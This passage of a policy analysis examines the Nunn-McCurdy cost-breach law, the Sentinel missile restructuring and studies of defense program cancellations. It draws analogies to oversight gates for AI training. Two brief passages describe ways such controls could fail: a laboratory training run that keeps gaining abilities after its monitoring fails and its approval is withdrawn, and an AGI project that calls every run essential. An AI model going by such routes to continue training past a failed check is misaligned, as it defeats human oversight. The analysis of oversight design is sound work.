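The second finding tends to get easier to make as a program goes on. Suppose the Army has spent $20 billion on a helicopter and needs another $20 billion to finish it, while a rival design would cost $25 billion. At the beginning, the rival would have saved $15 billion. Now it would cost $5 billion more than finishing the helicopter, so the Secretary can truthfully certify that there is no cheaper alternative. This is the right way to compare future costs, but it means the review after a late breach is a weak test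 of whether the program was a good idea. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came during production.

In December 2025, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 made small changes to this procedure. The Secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*. For the second finding, the Secretary used to consider whether an alternative could meet the "joint military requirement" and now considers only whether its capability would be "acceptable", which leaves more freedom to decide what counts as a substitute. The 60-day deadline, the five findings and the presumption of termination remain.

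### What changes for a program that continues

If the Secretary certifies the program, the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* requires the Secretary to restructure it to address the root causes of the overrun and to rescind its most recent milestone approval. If the Navy's missile had a critical breach midway through full development, it would lose its Milestone B approval and need a new one.

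Until it did, the Navy could not sign a new contract, or take up an option on an existing one or widen its scope. The milestone decision authority can make exceptions where the restructuring would otherwise waste resources, but must decide on them personally. This provision does not halt work the contractor is already doing under an existing contract, so engineers might continue to develop the missile for months without a valid milestone approval.

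The department must also regularly review the program and tell Congress which other programs had their funding cut to pay for the overrun. The section still requires the Secretary to withdraw any "associated certification" for the milestone, although Congress has since abolished the Milestone B certifications.

Since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, a program has been able to keep its milestone approval if a change in quantity, such as a smaller order, caused the breach. The milestone decision authority must determine that unit cost would otherwise have grown by less than 5 percent over the current baseline and less than 10 percent over the original one, and that the change in quantity did not result from rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. The Secretary of Defense must also determine that the usual steps would probably cost more than they were worth,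 and must send Congress both determinations with reasons.

The bomber in the example might qualify if the Air Force halved its order because a rival power had disarmed, but not if the Air Force could afford only 50 because the price kept rising. A program that qualifies also avoids the contract limits and the regular reviews, but the Secretary still has to certify it. In practice the two motives may be hard to separate, since a service worried about a weapon's price may also decide it needs fewer units.

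### What the rule does not measure

The thresholds measure growth from an estimate, so they are a poor guide to whether a weapon is good value. Suppose two radars each end up costing $300 million. One program estimated $290 million at the start and has no breach, while the other estimated $180 million and has a critical one. When Congress made the rule stricter in 2006, it hoped to encourage realistic estimates. But a low estimate helps a program win approval early on, and the program isn't penalized for it until years later.

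In 2006 Gary Payton, an Air Force official in charge of space programs, described the following sequence in a presentation called *Nunn-McCurdys Aren't Fun*. A low estimate produces a low budget, companies bid below the budget, and the government then keeps changing the plan. Five to ten years later, everyone recognises that the real cost is several times the bid. The breach may be when officials finally admit this. In 2001, for instance, several programs breached after a new administration chose to fund them at higher independent estimates, according to the Defense Department. The number of breaches can therefore rise because officials have become more honest about costs.

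The thresholds do not cover schedule or performance either. The Navy's missile could arrive five years late with a seeker that fails in rain without a breach if its unit cost stayed close to the baseline. The thresholds also exclude operating and support costs, so a program office could lower its unit cost by choosing a cheap engine that needs frequent repair.

Because the rule uses averages, large cost increases in part of a program can also go without a breach. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9 and 24 percent since the fiscal year 2008 budget, but the class as a whole had no breach. The department can designate parts of a program as major subprograms and measure them separately, but it had not done this for the individual carriers.

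Program managers can also change the program to stay under a threshold. A manager in the Marine Corps attack helicopter program reportedly said the program had cut a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". A smaller order normally raises the average cost, so this could work only if the dropped helicopters cost more than average. Cutting them may have been sensible, but Congress would have lost the warning that a breach provides.

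The rule applies only to major programs, which by definition exclude highly sensitive classified programs. In December 2024, however, Congress ordered guidance that would require service acquisition executives to report cost growth in the largest of these classified programs to the defense committees, and to follow the usual procedures after a critical breach.

### Proposals to change the law

The most detailed recent proposal is Representative John Garamendi's House bill, *H.R. 4372* (2025). It would give the service acquisition executive 30 days to decide whether a program had breached, and the department another 30 days to notify Congress. The Secretary would have to treat individual items, such as ships, as subprograms if a program had at least two that each cost more than $500 million. The bill would also add operating and support costs to the baseline and put the Secretary's reports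 on a public website.

Its most radical provision would bar the Secretary from certifying a program that has a second critical breach, and would require the Secretary to end the program within 90 days of completing the reassessment. POGO had proposed something similar in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, which calls the current law a "simple box-checking exercise". POGO wants the department to get explicit approval from Congress before continuing a program after its first critical breach, or after some larger number of breaches.

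Either version would take the final decision away from the department that wants the weapon. Congress might still save a failing program, perhaps because its factories are in members' districts, but it would have to do so openly. One flaw in the bill's version is that it makes no exception for breaches caused by a change in quantity, so the bomber could lose its protection because the Air Force had reduced its order twice for good reasons. Mandatory termination would also give officials a much stronger motive to avoid declaring a second breach, and the services would still make the initial determination.

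Shorter deadlines have fewer drawbacks. The Defense Department objects that early signs of a breach can be wrong and its leaders need time to cut costs or reduce a program's scope. These objections are a better argument against telling Congress about every alarming contractor report than against a 30-day limit on deciding what a completed cost report means. By 2011 the Joint Staff had set up a "trip wire" process to examine cost growth before it became a breach, so the department has accepted that earlier warnings are useful.

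Extending the rule to support costs is harder because they depend on decades of fuel prices, repairs and flying hours, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the available data may not be reliable enough. Adding them to the existing unit cost could also weaken the rule. If support makes up two-thirds of a weapon's lifetime cost, a 45 percent overrun in development and procurement is only a 15 percent overrun in the total. Congress would do better to set a separate threshold for support costs. As a more modest option, the research service suggests that the department's cost analysts use their annual report to compare original support estimates with actual spending.

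The House included a version of Garamendi's bill in its defense bill for fiscal year 2026, as POGO recounts, but the final act did not adopt its ban on a second certification, and the 45-day notice period is still in the U.S. Code. Supporters tried again the following year. The House passed its fiscal year 2027 bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. POGO had sought faster reporting, the inclusion of support costs and a role for Congress after a second critical breach. It reported on 18 September that the House bill contained two of these three changes. The Senate committee's bill had none of them, and the two chambers had not yet negotiated a final text.

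## What happened to programs that breached

After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must end the program or certify that it should continue, and Secretaries have nearly always certified. From 1997 to 2015, major programs had 53 critical breaches, and the Defense Department cancelled four programs, apparently in response. Most of the others continued with a new plan and a higher price.

### Counting the breaches

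The Defense Department's database of breaches starts in 1997, fifteen years after the law took effect. In 2011 GAO combined that database with a list from department officials and removed the duplicates, which were common because a program with a significant breach reports it every year until it gets a new baseline. If a program crossed both the significant and critical thresholds in the same report, GAO counted only the critical breach. If it crossed the significant threshold first and the critical one later, without a new baseline in between, GAO counted two breaches.

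Under these rules, 47 of the department's 134 major programs, about a third, breached at least once between 1997 and 2009, for a total of 74 breaches. Nearly 40 percent of the breaches came after a decision to start production, when a program has fewer options for restructuring.

The Congressional Research Service has published two later counts, both based on department figures.

| Count | Years covered | Critical | Significant | Total |
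|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (2011) | 1997–2009 | 39 | 35 | 74 |
| Congressional Research Service (2016) | 2007–2015 | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Congressional Research Service (2025) | 2012–2021 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Adding these totals would count many breaches twice, because GAO and the Congressional Research Service both cover 2007 to 2009. Both find 17 breaches in that period and disagree about only one, the E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft, which officials first classed as a significant breach and soon reclassified as critical. GAO's 29 critical breaches for 1997–2006 can therefore be added to the research service's 24 for 2007–2015, which gives the total of 53.

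The Congressional Research Service's 2025 count overlaps with the last five of those. If it uses the same rules as the department's earlier list, released in mid-2015, about seven more critical breaches occurred between then and the end of 2021.

### How many programs ended

In December 2001 the department cancelled the Navy Area program, a ship-based defense against ballistic missiles. It said the program's Nunn-McCurdy breach was part of the reason, while GAO cites poor performance and the prospect of further cost and schedule problems. Analysts and officials could not recall an earlier program that had ended because of such a breach.

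For the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the Army had assumed it could increase production quickly by using an airframe that Bell Helicopter built for commercial customers, but the commercial business never materialized. Congress learned of the program's critical breach in July 2008. Soon afterwards John Young, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, consulted senior Army officials and cancelled the program. Army Secretary Pete Geren defended the decision, saying that the cost and schedule behind the contract award were "no longer valid".

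The other two programs were the VH-71 presidential helicopter and the Joint Tactical Radio System's Ground Mobile Radios, which were for Army vehicles. The department ended both after Congress made termination the default in 2009.

Four cancellations after 53 critical breaches is a rate of about 8 percent, but the true rate depends on what caused each cancellation. GAO lists five programs that breached and later ended, but considers it unclear whether the breach was the reason. One is the VH-71, which is already among the four because the Congressional Research Service counts it as a cancellation after a breach. The others are the Comanche helicopter, the Land Warrior soldier equipment, a small submarine for Navy commandos and an Army missile munition. The rate is 15 percent if breaches ended all five programs and 6 percent if they ended none.

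The sample is also small, so four cancellations in 53 are compatible with anywhere from about a 2 to an 18 percent chance that the next critical breach will lead to cancellation. The fates of the seven or so programs that breached between mid-2015 and 2021 could also change the estimate, but the published count omits their names.

POGO instead counts four terminations among 37 programs with breaches since 2007. This seems to combine two parts of the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report that cover different periods. The 37 are breaches, not programs, and 13 of them were significant breaches, which don't require the Secretary to choose between termination and certification. The report's four cancellations include Navy Area, from 2001. For 2007–2015, the better figure is three cancellations after 24 critical breaches, or one in eight.

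The 2009 law that made termination the default had no clear effect on how often the department cancelled programs. Of the roughly 32 critical breaches before the law, two led to cancellation, as did two of the roughly 21 from then through 2015. One fewer cancellation in the later period would have made its rate slightly lower than the earlier one.

### Critical breaches since 2007

| Year | Programs with a critical breach |
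|---|---|
| 2007 | C-5 transport aircraft upgrade |
| 2008 | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellite; Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter (cancelled); VH-71 presidential helicopter (cancelled) |
| 2009 | F-35 fighter; Wideband Global SATCOM satellite; Remote Minehunting System; DDG 1000 destroyer; aircraft missile-warning system; Apache Block III helicopter; E-2D Hawkeye aircraft |
| 2010 | Chemical weapons destruction; Global Hawk drone; Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle; Excalibur artillery shell |
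| 2011 | JLENS cruise missile sensor; C-130 transport aircraft upgrade; AIM-9X missile; Ground Mobile Radios (cancelled) |
| 2012 | Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle rocket |
| 2013 | Joint Precision Approach and Landing System; a vertical take-off drone |
| 2014 | Joint Standoff Weapon |
| 2015 | Remote Minehunting System, for the second time |
| Mid-2015 to 2021 | About seven, which the published count does not name |
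| 2024 | Sentinel missile |

The table marks only the cancellations that the Congressional Research Service links to a breach, and the years after 2021 may be incomplete.

These breaches differ greatly in seriousness. The rocket program breached in 2012 because Congress had just reclassified it as a major program. In the Excalibur program, the Army concluded that it needed fewer shells and cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264. The unit cost then rose by nearly 200 percent, but the program's total cost fell by 36 percent.

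Most of the 74 breaches in GAO's study had several causes. Engineering and design problems were the most common, cited in 50 breaches, followed by schedule problems in 44 and changes in quantity in 41.

### Programs that breached more than once

Eighteen of GAO's 47 programs breached at least twice, and they accounted for 45 of the 74 breaches. The Space Based Infrared System High, a group of missile-warning satellites, had four. GAO had found in 2003 that the program was too immature to enter development and relied on overly optimistic assumptions, including about how much existing software it could reuse. The F-35 and the Global Hawk drone had three breaches each. Of the 18 repeat breachers, only the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter did not receive certification after a critical breach.

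Some repeat breaches were a single overrun that kept growing. Between 2007 and 2015, 13 programs had a significant breach, which required only a report to Congress. Five of them went on to a critical breach by 2015, all within four years. The department cancelled two of the five, the helicopter and the Ground Mobile Radios.

Second critical breaches were much rarer. Of the 20 programs that had a critical breach between 2007 and 2015 and were not cancelled (three others were), only the Remote Minehunting System had another in that period. This might mean that forced restructuring works much better than a report alone.

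The comparison makes restructuring look better than it is, though, because the department can reset the original baseline to the higher cost after a critical breach, while a program with only a significant breach may already be close to the critical threshold. Several of the 20 had also breached before 2007, and the programs that breached late in the period had little time to breach again.

### The Sentinel missile

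Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile that has been in service for more than 50 years. The program began in September 2016 and passed Milestone B in September 2020, when the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman to build the missile. The Air Force then hoped for a first flight in 2023 and a first operational capability in 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

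The original estimate for the Sentinel missile program was about $77.7 billion. By the time the Pentagon declared a critical breach in January 2024, the program was on track to cost about $160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Most of the increase came not from the missile but from the silos and launch control centers, which the Air Force had to build or rebuild across thousands of miles. Northrop Grumman describes a system of 450 silos, 24 launch centers and about 8,000 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

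In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, judging it too important to national security to cancel. It told the Air Force to restructure the program and estimated the revised version would cost $140.9 billion. That was about $19 billion less than continuing with the existing plan, but 81 percent above the original estimate. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment rescinded the program's Milestone B approval and its baselines.

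#### Work without a milestone approval

Development continued after the Pentagon withdrew the approval. *Delivering deterrence*, a February 2026 U.S. Air Force statement, says the service and its contractors kept working on the missile, the command systems and the supporting infrastructure throughout the restructuring. The Air Force reported that they tested the first-stage motor in March 2025 and the second-stage motor in July, and assembled a complete three-stage missile for ground tests that fall.

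In February 2026 the Air Force was also about to start building a prototype silo in Utah. By September it had stacked a full missile on a test pad at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and Northrop Grumman said a critical design review had confirmed the missile's maturity. Defense Daily's *Components' Test Site for LGM-35A Sentinel Finishes Construction at Vandenberg* reports that a building for preparing test missiles opened at the base on 5 November and was the first Sentinel military construction project the Air Force had completed there.

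The law allows all this, because it lets work under existing contracts continue. Stopping might also have delayed Sentinel and raised its cost, since a motor test gives engineers useful information whatever happens to the silos. But the program reached a major design review and prepared for flight tests without valid approval for full development. An official who refused the new Milestone B would now have to stop a program with a finished test missile and, by Northrop Grumman's count, more than 10,000 specialists and 500 suppliers.

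The same arrangement would be more dangerous at the national laboratory. If an official withdrew approval for a training run because the monitoring software had failed, but the laboratory could continue any run already under way, the model would keep gaining abilities during the months the director spent rewriting the safety case. Withdrawing approval would protect people only if the run also had to stop.

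#### The schedule

The Air Force expects a first flight from a pad at Vandenberg in 2027, and the first full test from a silo will follow in 2028, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) explains. GAO was referring to the silo test when it reported in February 2026 that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. By September 2026 the Air Force was aiming for June 2027 for the pad launch.

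Software could delay the program further. GAO reported that almost ten years after the program started, the Air Force and Northrop Grumman had not finalized the software design or the measures for tracking its progress. Program officials doubted that the company could finish the software on time.

These delays keep the old missile in service longer. GAO found that Air Force officials were assessing whether they could operate Minuteman III through 2050, and warned that keeping it that long carries its own risks. The missile's age also helps explain the certification, since cancelling Sentinel would have left the Air Force with no replacement in development.

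#### New silos and a new Milestone B

As part of the restructuring, the Air Force dropped its plan to convert existing Minuteman sites. It said in a Federal Register notice of 9 October 2026 that this approach "could not be carried forward" because of cost, schedule and engineering problems. It now plans to build new silos (The Vanguard USA, *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*) and may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

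The change also requires a new environmental review, with a draft due in fall 2027 and a final version in spring 2028. In February 2026 the Air Force said it would complete the restructuring and get a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that General Dale White, who oversees the program, was still working toward that goal in September and that the Pentagon was considering a December decision.

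On 2 December 2026 Interfax reported, citing Northrop Grumman, that the Air Force had approved the start of flight tests in 2027. No new Milestone B approval had been reported by then. If the decision comes in December, the department will recommit to full development more than a year before the Air Force finishes the environmental review of the silos, the part of the program that caused most of the overrun.

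The cost is also uncertain. The Pentagon made its estimate of $140.9 billion in July 2024, before the Air Force had evaluated its new plan for the silos. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that new figures were still not ready in September 2026. Air Force Times (2026) describes the cost as "at least" $141 billion. An independent estimate at the new Milestone B should show whether the restructuring has saved any money.

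### Whether the rule has any force

POGO sees the small number of cancellations as evidence that the law isn't working. It cites Sentinel and the F-35, which the department kept after enormous overruns. The Secretary can certify almost any program the military badly wants, and future program managers have little reason to expect cancellation given the record since 1997.

But a low cancellation rate shows that the Secretary certifies too readily only if many of the certified programs should have been cancelled. It would have made no sense to cancel Excalibur because the Army needed fewer shells. Sentinel is a harder case, though a Secretary could reasonably decide that the country needed a new missile even at $141 billion. Judging these decisions requires comparing each certified program with the alternatives available at the time, and the published counts don't include that comparison.

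Sentinel reveals a weakness in using cancellation as the threat. The more essential officials consider a weapon, the harder it is to believe that the Secretary will cancel it. A state AGI project would probably have the same problem. If its leaders believed that a rival country was close behind, they could describe almost every training run as essential to national security.

In *DOD Cost Overruns*, Sullivan (2011) told a Senate subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the law's certification process was useful for holding programs accountable and restructuring them. But he said its effect was limited because programs generally already had serious problems by the time they breached.

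The analysis of causes that the 2009 law requires has sometimes corrected a program's own explanation for its breach. The Navy cut its order for DDG 1000 destroyers from ten to three, and the department's cost report attributed the breach to that cut rather than to poor performance. The analysis found that the program had also struggled with ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. The Army's Apache helicopter program attributed its breach to a decision to add 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than upgraded ones. The Pentagon's cost analysts estimated that the program would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

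Sentinel's restructuring led officials to reconsider requirements that had been driving up the cost. White said one of the first steps was to bring together the four-star officers responsible for the requirements for a "hard conversation", starting with the size of the launch control complexes. The Air Force might eventually have faced the same problem without the law, since converting the old silos had become impractical. But the breach gave it a deadline for explaining the overrun and a reason to revisit decisions made before 2020.

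Congress copied the law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2010, which set similar reporting rules for major intelligence programs whose costs grow by 15 or 25 percent. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have applied the idea to the Department of Homeland Security and added thresholds for delays of 180 and 365 days. This shows that legislators liked the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the rule works than a fall in costs would be.

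The evidence suggests that the cost-breach rule makes officials change troubled programs but rarely makes them cancel one. A program with a critical breach normally loses its milestone approval and has to produce a new plan, so calling the rule "toothless" is too strong. But it is a poor model for anyone who needs a rule that reliably stops programs.

### Why breaches became less common

Programs have breached less often over time, as we would expect if the law deterred overruns. According to the Congressional Research Service, breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Critical breaches fell by a similar proportion, from 3 a year to 1.2.

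The earlier average is unusually high because of four years, 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009, which had 46 of the 74 breaches. The other nine years averaged 3.1. The peak in 2005 and 2006 followed the new rule that measured costs against the original baseline, which exposed overruns that had built up over many years. In 2001 and 2009 new administrations took office and the department did not submit its usual annual set of cost reports, which may have affected when breaches appeared. The overruns in those four years were real, so leaving them out would understate the fall. But the fall from 5.7 to 2.4 partly reflects the rule change and the backlog of older overruns.

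The timing is also inconclusive. Programs had 25 breaches in the four years from 2007 to 2010 and 12 from 2011 to mid-2015. The rate has stayed roughly level since, if the two Congressional Research Service counts follow the same rules. A drop around 2011 is consistent with the 2009 reforms having worked, but also with most of the other explanations the research service lists, including tight budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programs, earlier cancellation of troubled ones and unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's acquisition office. The service found that few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself.

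Fewer new programs would reduce the number of breaches even if managers controlled costs no better. A fairer measure would be annual breaches per active program, adjusted for how far along the programs were. Higher initial estimates would also reduce breaches without necessarily making the weapons cheaper.

Officials may also have become better at avoiding the thresholds. The Joint Staff's "trip wire" reviews covered some programs once their costs had grown by 10 percent over the current baseline or 25 percent over the original one. After an early review, officials could fix a program's problems or cut its scope just enough to avoid a breach, and either would lower the number of breaches. Officials told GAO in 2011 that it was too early to know whether the reviews prevented critical breaches.

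The cost reports don't help much in separating these explanations. The Congressional Research Service found that some reports from 2012 to 2022 included technical reasons for a breach, while others listed only cost growth as the reason.

The number of breaches can also fall even when overruns are large. In 2009, GAO applied the thresholds to research and development costs alone and found 13 programs that would have breached, nine of them critically, but had not breached under the actual rule. The count also gives every critical breach the same weight, so Sentinel, whose estimated cost rose by $63 billion, counts the same as Excalibur, whose total cost fell.

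## How often programs are cancelled, and whether gates are the cause

Few programs have ended because of a Nunn-McCurdy breach, but the Pentagon also cancels programs for other reasons. David McNicol and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, have counted these cancellations over more than four decades. They compared programs that began under different acquisition rules to see whether the rules affected how many the Pentagon cancelled.

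### What counts as a cancellation

*Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol 2017) counts a program as cancelled if it produced no complete weapons, or only ones used for testing and development. By this definition, 58 (19 percent) of the 312 major programs that entered full development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009 were cancelled. The rate was 14 percent for the Navy, 23 percent for the Army and 26 percent for programs shared by several services, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

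The definition leaves out programs that the department cut short, such as the F-22, even though the Air Force bought only 29 percent of the fighters planned at Milestone B. Such deep cuts were fairly unusual. Of 162 completed programs, there were 24 in which the department bought less than half the planned quantity, and in the median program it bought all of it.

Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of Milestone B, and 46 of the 58 programs were still in full development when cancelled. Only one, the C-27J transport aircraft, had reached full-rate production. This pattern is partly a result of the definition of cancellation, which excludes programs that have delivered weapons to troops.

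### Cancellation rates under different rules

McNicol grouped programs by the rules in force when they passed what is now Milestone B, and by whether defense money was scarce or plentiful at the time. The earliest group predates Packard's 1969 reforms but comes after Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara introduced a simpler version of milestones in 1964.

| Rules in force | Years programs passed Milestone B | Funding | Later cancelled |
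|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara's first milestones | 1965–1969 | Scarce | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Packard's review council | 1970–1980 | Scarce | 11 of 73 (15%) |
| Packard's review council | 1981–1982 | Plentiful | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Council after changes by Deputy Secretary Frank Carlucci | 1983–1986 | Plentiful | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Council after changes by Deputy Secretary Frank Carlucci | 1987–1989 | Scarce | 11 of 27 (41%) |
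| Defense Acquisition Board | 1990–1993 and 2001–2002 | Scarce | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| "Acquisition Reform", with looser oversight | 1994–2000 | Scarce | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| Defense Acquisition Board | 2003–2009 | Plentiful | 12 of 43 (28%) |

The percentages here come from McNicol's counts, because one of his printed percentages does not match its count.

To test whether the rules mattered, McNicol assumed that every program in a given funding climate had the same chance of cancellation. He then calculated how often chance alone would produce each group's result. When money was scarce, the average cancellation rate was 18.4 percent. At that rate, about five of the 27 programs from 1987–1989 would have been cancelled, but 11 were. Chance would produce a number that high only about 0.6 percent of the time, which is statistically significant even after correcting for the many groups tested. No other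 group differed significantly from the average.

McNicol doubts that the rules caused even this exception. The Cold War ended soon after these programs began, which removed much of the reason for new nuclear weapons such as the Small ICBM. The Reagan administration had also started about nine programs a year while procurement money was falling. Eight of the 11 cancellations came in fiscal years 1990 to 1993.

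McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015) reached the same overall result in an earlier paper, *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, which covered 278 programs that passed the milestone between 1970 and 2007. They found that most changes in the rules "have not been significantly associated" with changes in cancellation rates, and therefore expected further changes of the same general kind to make little difference.

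This is weaker evidence against gates than it may seem, because the groups are small. Three cancellations among 24 programs, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 32 percent, so Packard's reforms could have doubled or halved the cancellation rate without the tests detecting the change. Every group also had some kind of milestone review, so the studies compare one set of gates with another and can't be used to estimate how many programs the department would have cancelled with no gates.

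### Cancellations follow the money

Falling budgets had a much clearer effect. Of the 58 cancellations, 21 came in fiscal years 1986 to 1994 and another 11 in 2009 to 2013, both periods when procurement funding was falling. The department cancelled about 2.3 programs a year in those periods and about 0.7 a year in the others. In the first period, annual procurement funding fell from $183.9 billion to $64.8 billion, in 2017 dollars.

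If every program had the same chance of cancellation each year, this many cancellations would occur by chance only 0.3 percent of the time in the first period and 4 percent in the second. A program's chance of cancellation depended on funding in the year of the decision to cancel, and hardly at all on whether money had been scarce or plentiful when it passed Milestone B.

In one exception, procurement funding fell by almost half between 1969 and 1975, but few cancellations followed. McNicol argues that much of the earlier money had paid for munitions and replacement aircraft during the Vietnam War, so the cuts affected new weapons less. This is plausible, but he came up with it to explain a case that didn't fit the pattern.

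A budget cut also doesn't explain why the department cancels one program and keeps another. If the Navy must save $2 billion, it might cancel a missile whose seeker repeatedly fails and keep a radar that works. McNicol and colleagues count such a cancellation as a failure of the acquisition process, even though the budget determined its timing. They contrast it with cancellations caused by a changed threat, and with programs the department should never have started because it could not expect to afford them.

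Cost growth alone rarely ended a program. In the 2015 paper, 50 of the 176 programs with cost data had unit-cost growth of at least 50 percent, and the department cancelled ten of them, or 20 percent. It cancelled 12 percent of the programs with less growth. But the data cover fewer than half of the cancelled programs and probably understate their overruns. If unit costs had also grown by at least 50 percent in all the missing cancelled programs, the 20 percent rate would rise to nearly half.

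### Who stopped the programs

McNicol used cost reports, which usually identify who initiated a cancellation, and some online searches to attribute 23 of the 58 cancellations to the Secretary of Defense's office, 21 to the military departments, ten to Congress and four to the White House. The count for the Secretary's office is probably too high, because he assigned it every case where he found no evidence that another body was responsible. The formal record can also be misleading, because a service that expects Congress or the Secretary to cancel its program may cancel it first to keep control of the money.

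Six well-known cases show how varied the occasions were:

| Program | Who stopped it | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM II, a nuclear missile for bombers | President George H. W. Bush | An order in September 1991, as the Cold War was ending |
| Ground-launched Tacit Rainbow, a missile for attacking radars | The Secretary of Defense | The budget for fiscal years 1992 and 1993, which left it out |
| Crusader howitzer | Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | An announcement in May 2002, while the next year's budget was before Congress |
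| Comanche helicopter | Army leaders | A review of Army aviation that ended in February 2004 |
| VH-71 presidential helicopter | Secretary Robert Gates | His budget recommendations of April 2009, after a critical cost breach |
| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, a Marine landing craft | Secretary Robert Gates | A package of budget savings in January 2011 |

None of these decisions came at a milestone review. Six famous cases can't establish how often reviews stop programs, but they show that senior leaders don't need a gate to cancel a program. Cost reports clearly attributed seven cancellations to a Secretary of Defense, and Robert Gates was responsible for at least four. McNicol thinks this is enough to explain the high cancellation rate among programs that passed Milestone B from 2003 to 2009.

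Officials who run the gates have sometimes initiated cancellations too. According to the 2015 paper, the Pentagon's acquisition chief or a service acquisition executive initiated four of the ten cancellations from the early and mid-2000s, compared with two of 25 over the previous fifteen years. The authors link the increase to more active oversight after 2000. But it does not show that milestone reviews had become stricter, because these officials can also cancel a program between reviews, as the acquisition chief John Young did with the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter.

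### Refusals that don't appear in the count

Neither cancellation paper counts how often an official refused a program at a milestone. Both also exclude programs that ended before Milestone B, such as Crusader. If the milestone decision authority refused to let the Navy's missile into full development and the Navy abandoned it, the missile would not be counted in the cancellation rate.

A strict gate could therefore lower the cancellation rate. Suppose the services propose 100 programs, 20 of them so weak that the department will eventually cancel them if they are approved. If a lenient official approves all 100, the cancellation rate is 20 percent. If a strict official refuses 15 of the weak ones, 85 programs pass and the department later cancels five, or about 6 percent. The strict official has stopped more weak programs at the gate, but anyone looking only at cancellations after Milestone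 B would think the department had become less willing to stop them.

Even a record of formal refusals would miss many cases in which a review delays or changes a program. A program manager who hears that the deciding official is unhappy with a missile's seeker may postpone the review for a year, or withdraw the missile and propose a simpler one, so the official never has to refuse. The decisions that appear in public records are often deferrals, such as those for the Patriot missile and the F-35, and purchases of both continued anyway.

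Measuring a gate's effect properly would require a list of every program that had prepared for a review, including those that never reached it. For each one, researchers would need to know what the evidence looked like before the review and whether the official approved, changed, delayed or rejected the program. They would need the same information about a national laboratory's training runs. If the laboratory's director withdrew a weak safety case after an informal warning, the official's record would show no refusal, even though the gate had worked.

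### Whether reviews hold down costs

Gates might also improve programs without stopping them, and the institute's cost studies give this idea some support. The studies measure growth in unit cost after Milestone B, excluding inflation, and they adjust for changes in quantity, which the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds do not.

*Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Tate and colleagues, 2016) measured procurement cost per unit and included some unfinished programs. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) also counted development costs and used only finished programs. The figures below are averages for programs that passed Milestone B when money was scarce.

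| Years programs passed Milestone B | Growth in procurement cost per unit (2016 paper) | Growth in development and procurement cost per unit (2018 report) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 90% | 74% |
| 1970–1980 | 36% | 37% |
| 1987–1989 | 42% | 34% |
| 1990–1993 | 35% | 40%, including 2001–2002 |
| 1994–2000 | 78% | 31% |
| 2001–2002 | 113% | Included with 1990–1993 |

On both measures, average growth fell by at least half after Packard's reforms. McNamara's process had combined approval for full development with approval for production. Packard separated them and, as part of his "fly before you buy" policy, added an earlier phase for reducing technical risk. The Pentagon's comptroller, who oversees the budget, also helped enforce the rule that programs needed approval to advance.

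McNicol and colleagues suggest that reviews could restrain costs in two ways. Officials might correct a program at the review, or the services might avoid proposing risky programs because they expect a review. For example, the Navy might choose a proven missile seeker over a more ambitious one because it expects reviewers to ask for flight-test results. The missile would then pass its review easily, and nobody would record that the gate had influenced the choice.

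#### How much the 1960s comparison can bear

Only 16 programs date from the 1960s, and three of them had extreme overruns. Each original Short Range Attack Missile cost more than five times the first estimate. Without those three programs, procurement costs grew by an average of 47 percent in the 1960s and 36 percent in the 1970s, a difference that is not statistically significant. The reforms seem to have worked mainly by making extreme overruns rarer. In the 2018 report, three of the 16 programs from the 1960s had overruns of at least 134 percent, compared with two of the 94 later programs that began when money was scarce.

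Packard also dropped the "total package" contracts that McNamara had favored, in which a company agreed to fixed prices for both development and production before anyone had built the weapon. Five of the 16 programs used these or similar fixed-price contracts, and their procurement costs grew by an average of 131 percent, compared with 72 percent for the others. Some of the improvement after 1969 therefore came from dropping these contracts, which the department could have done without milestone reviews.

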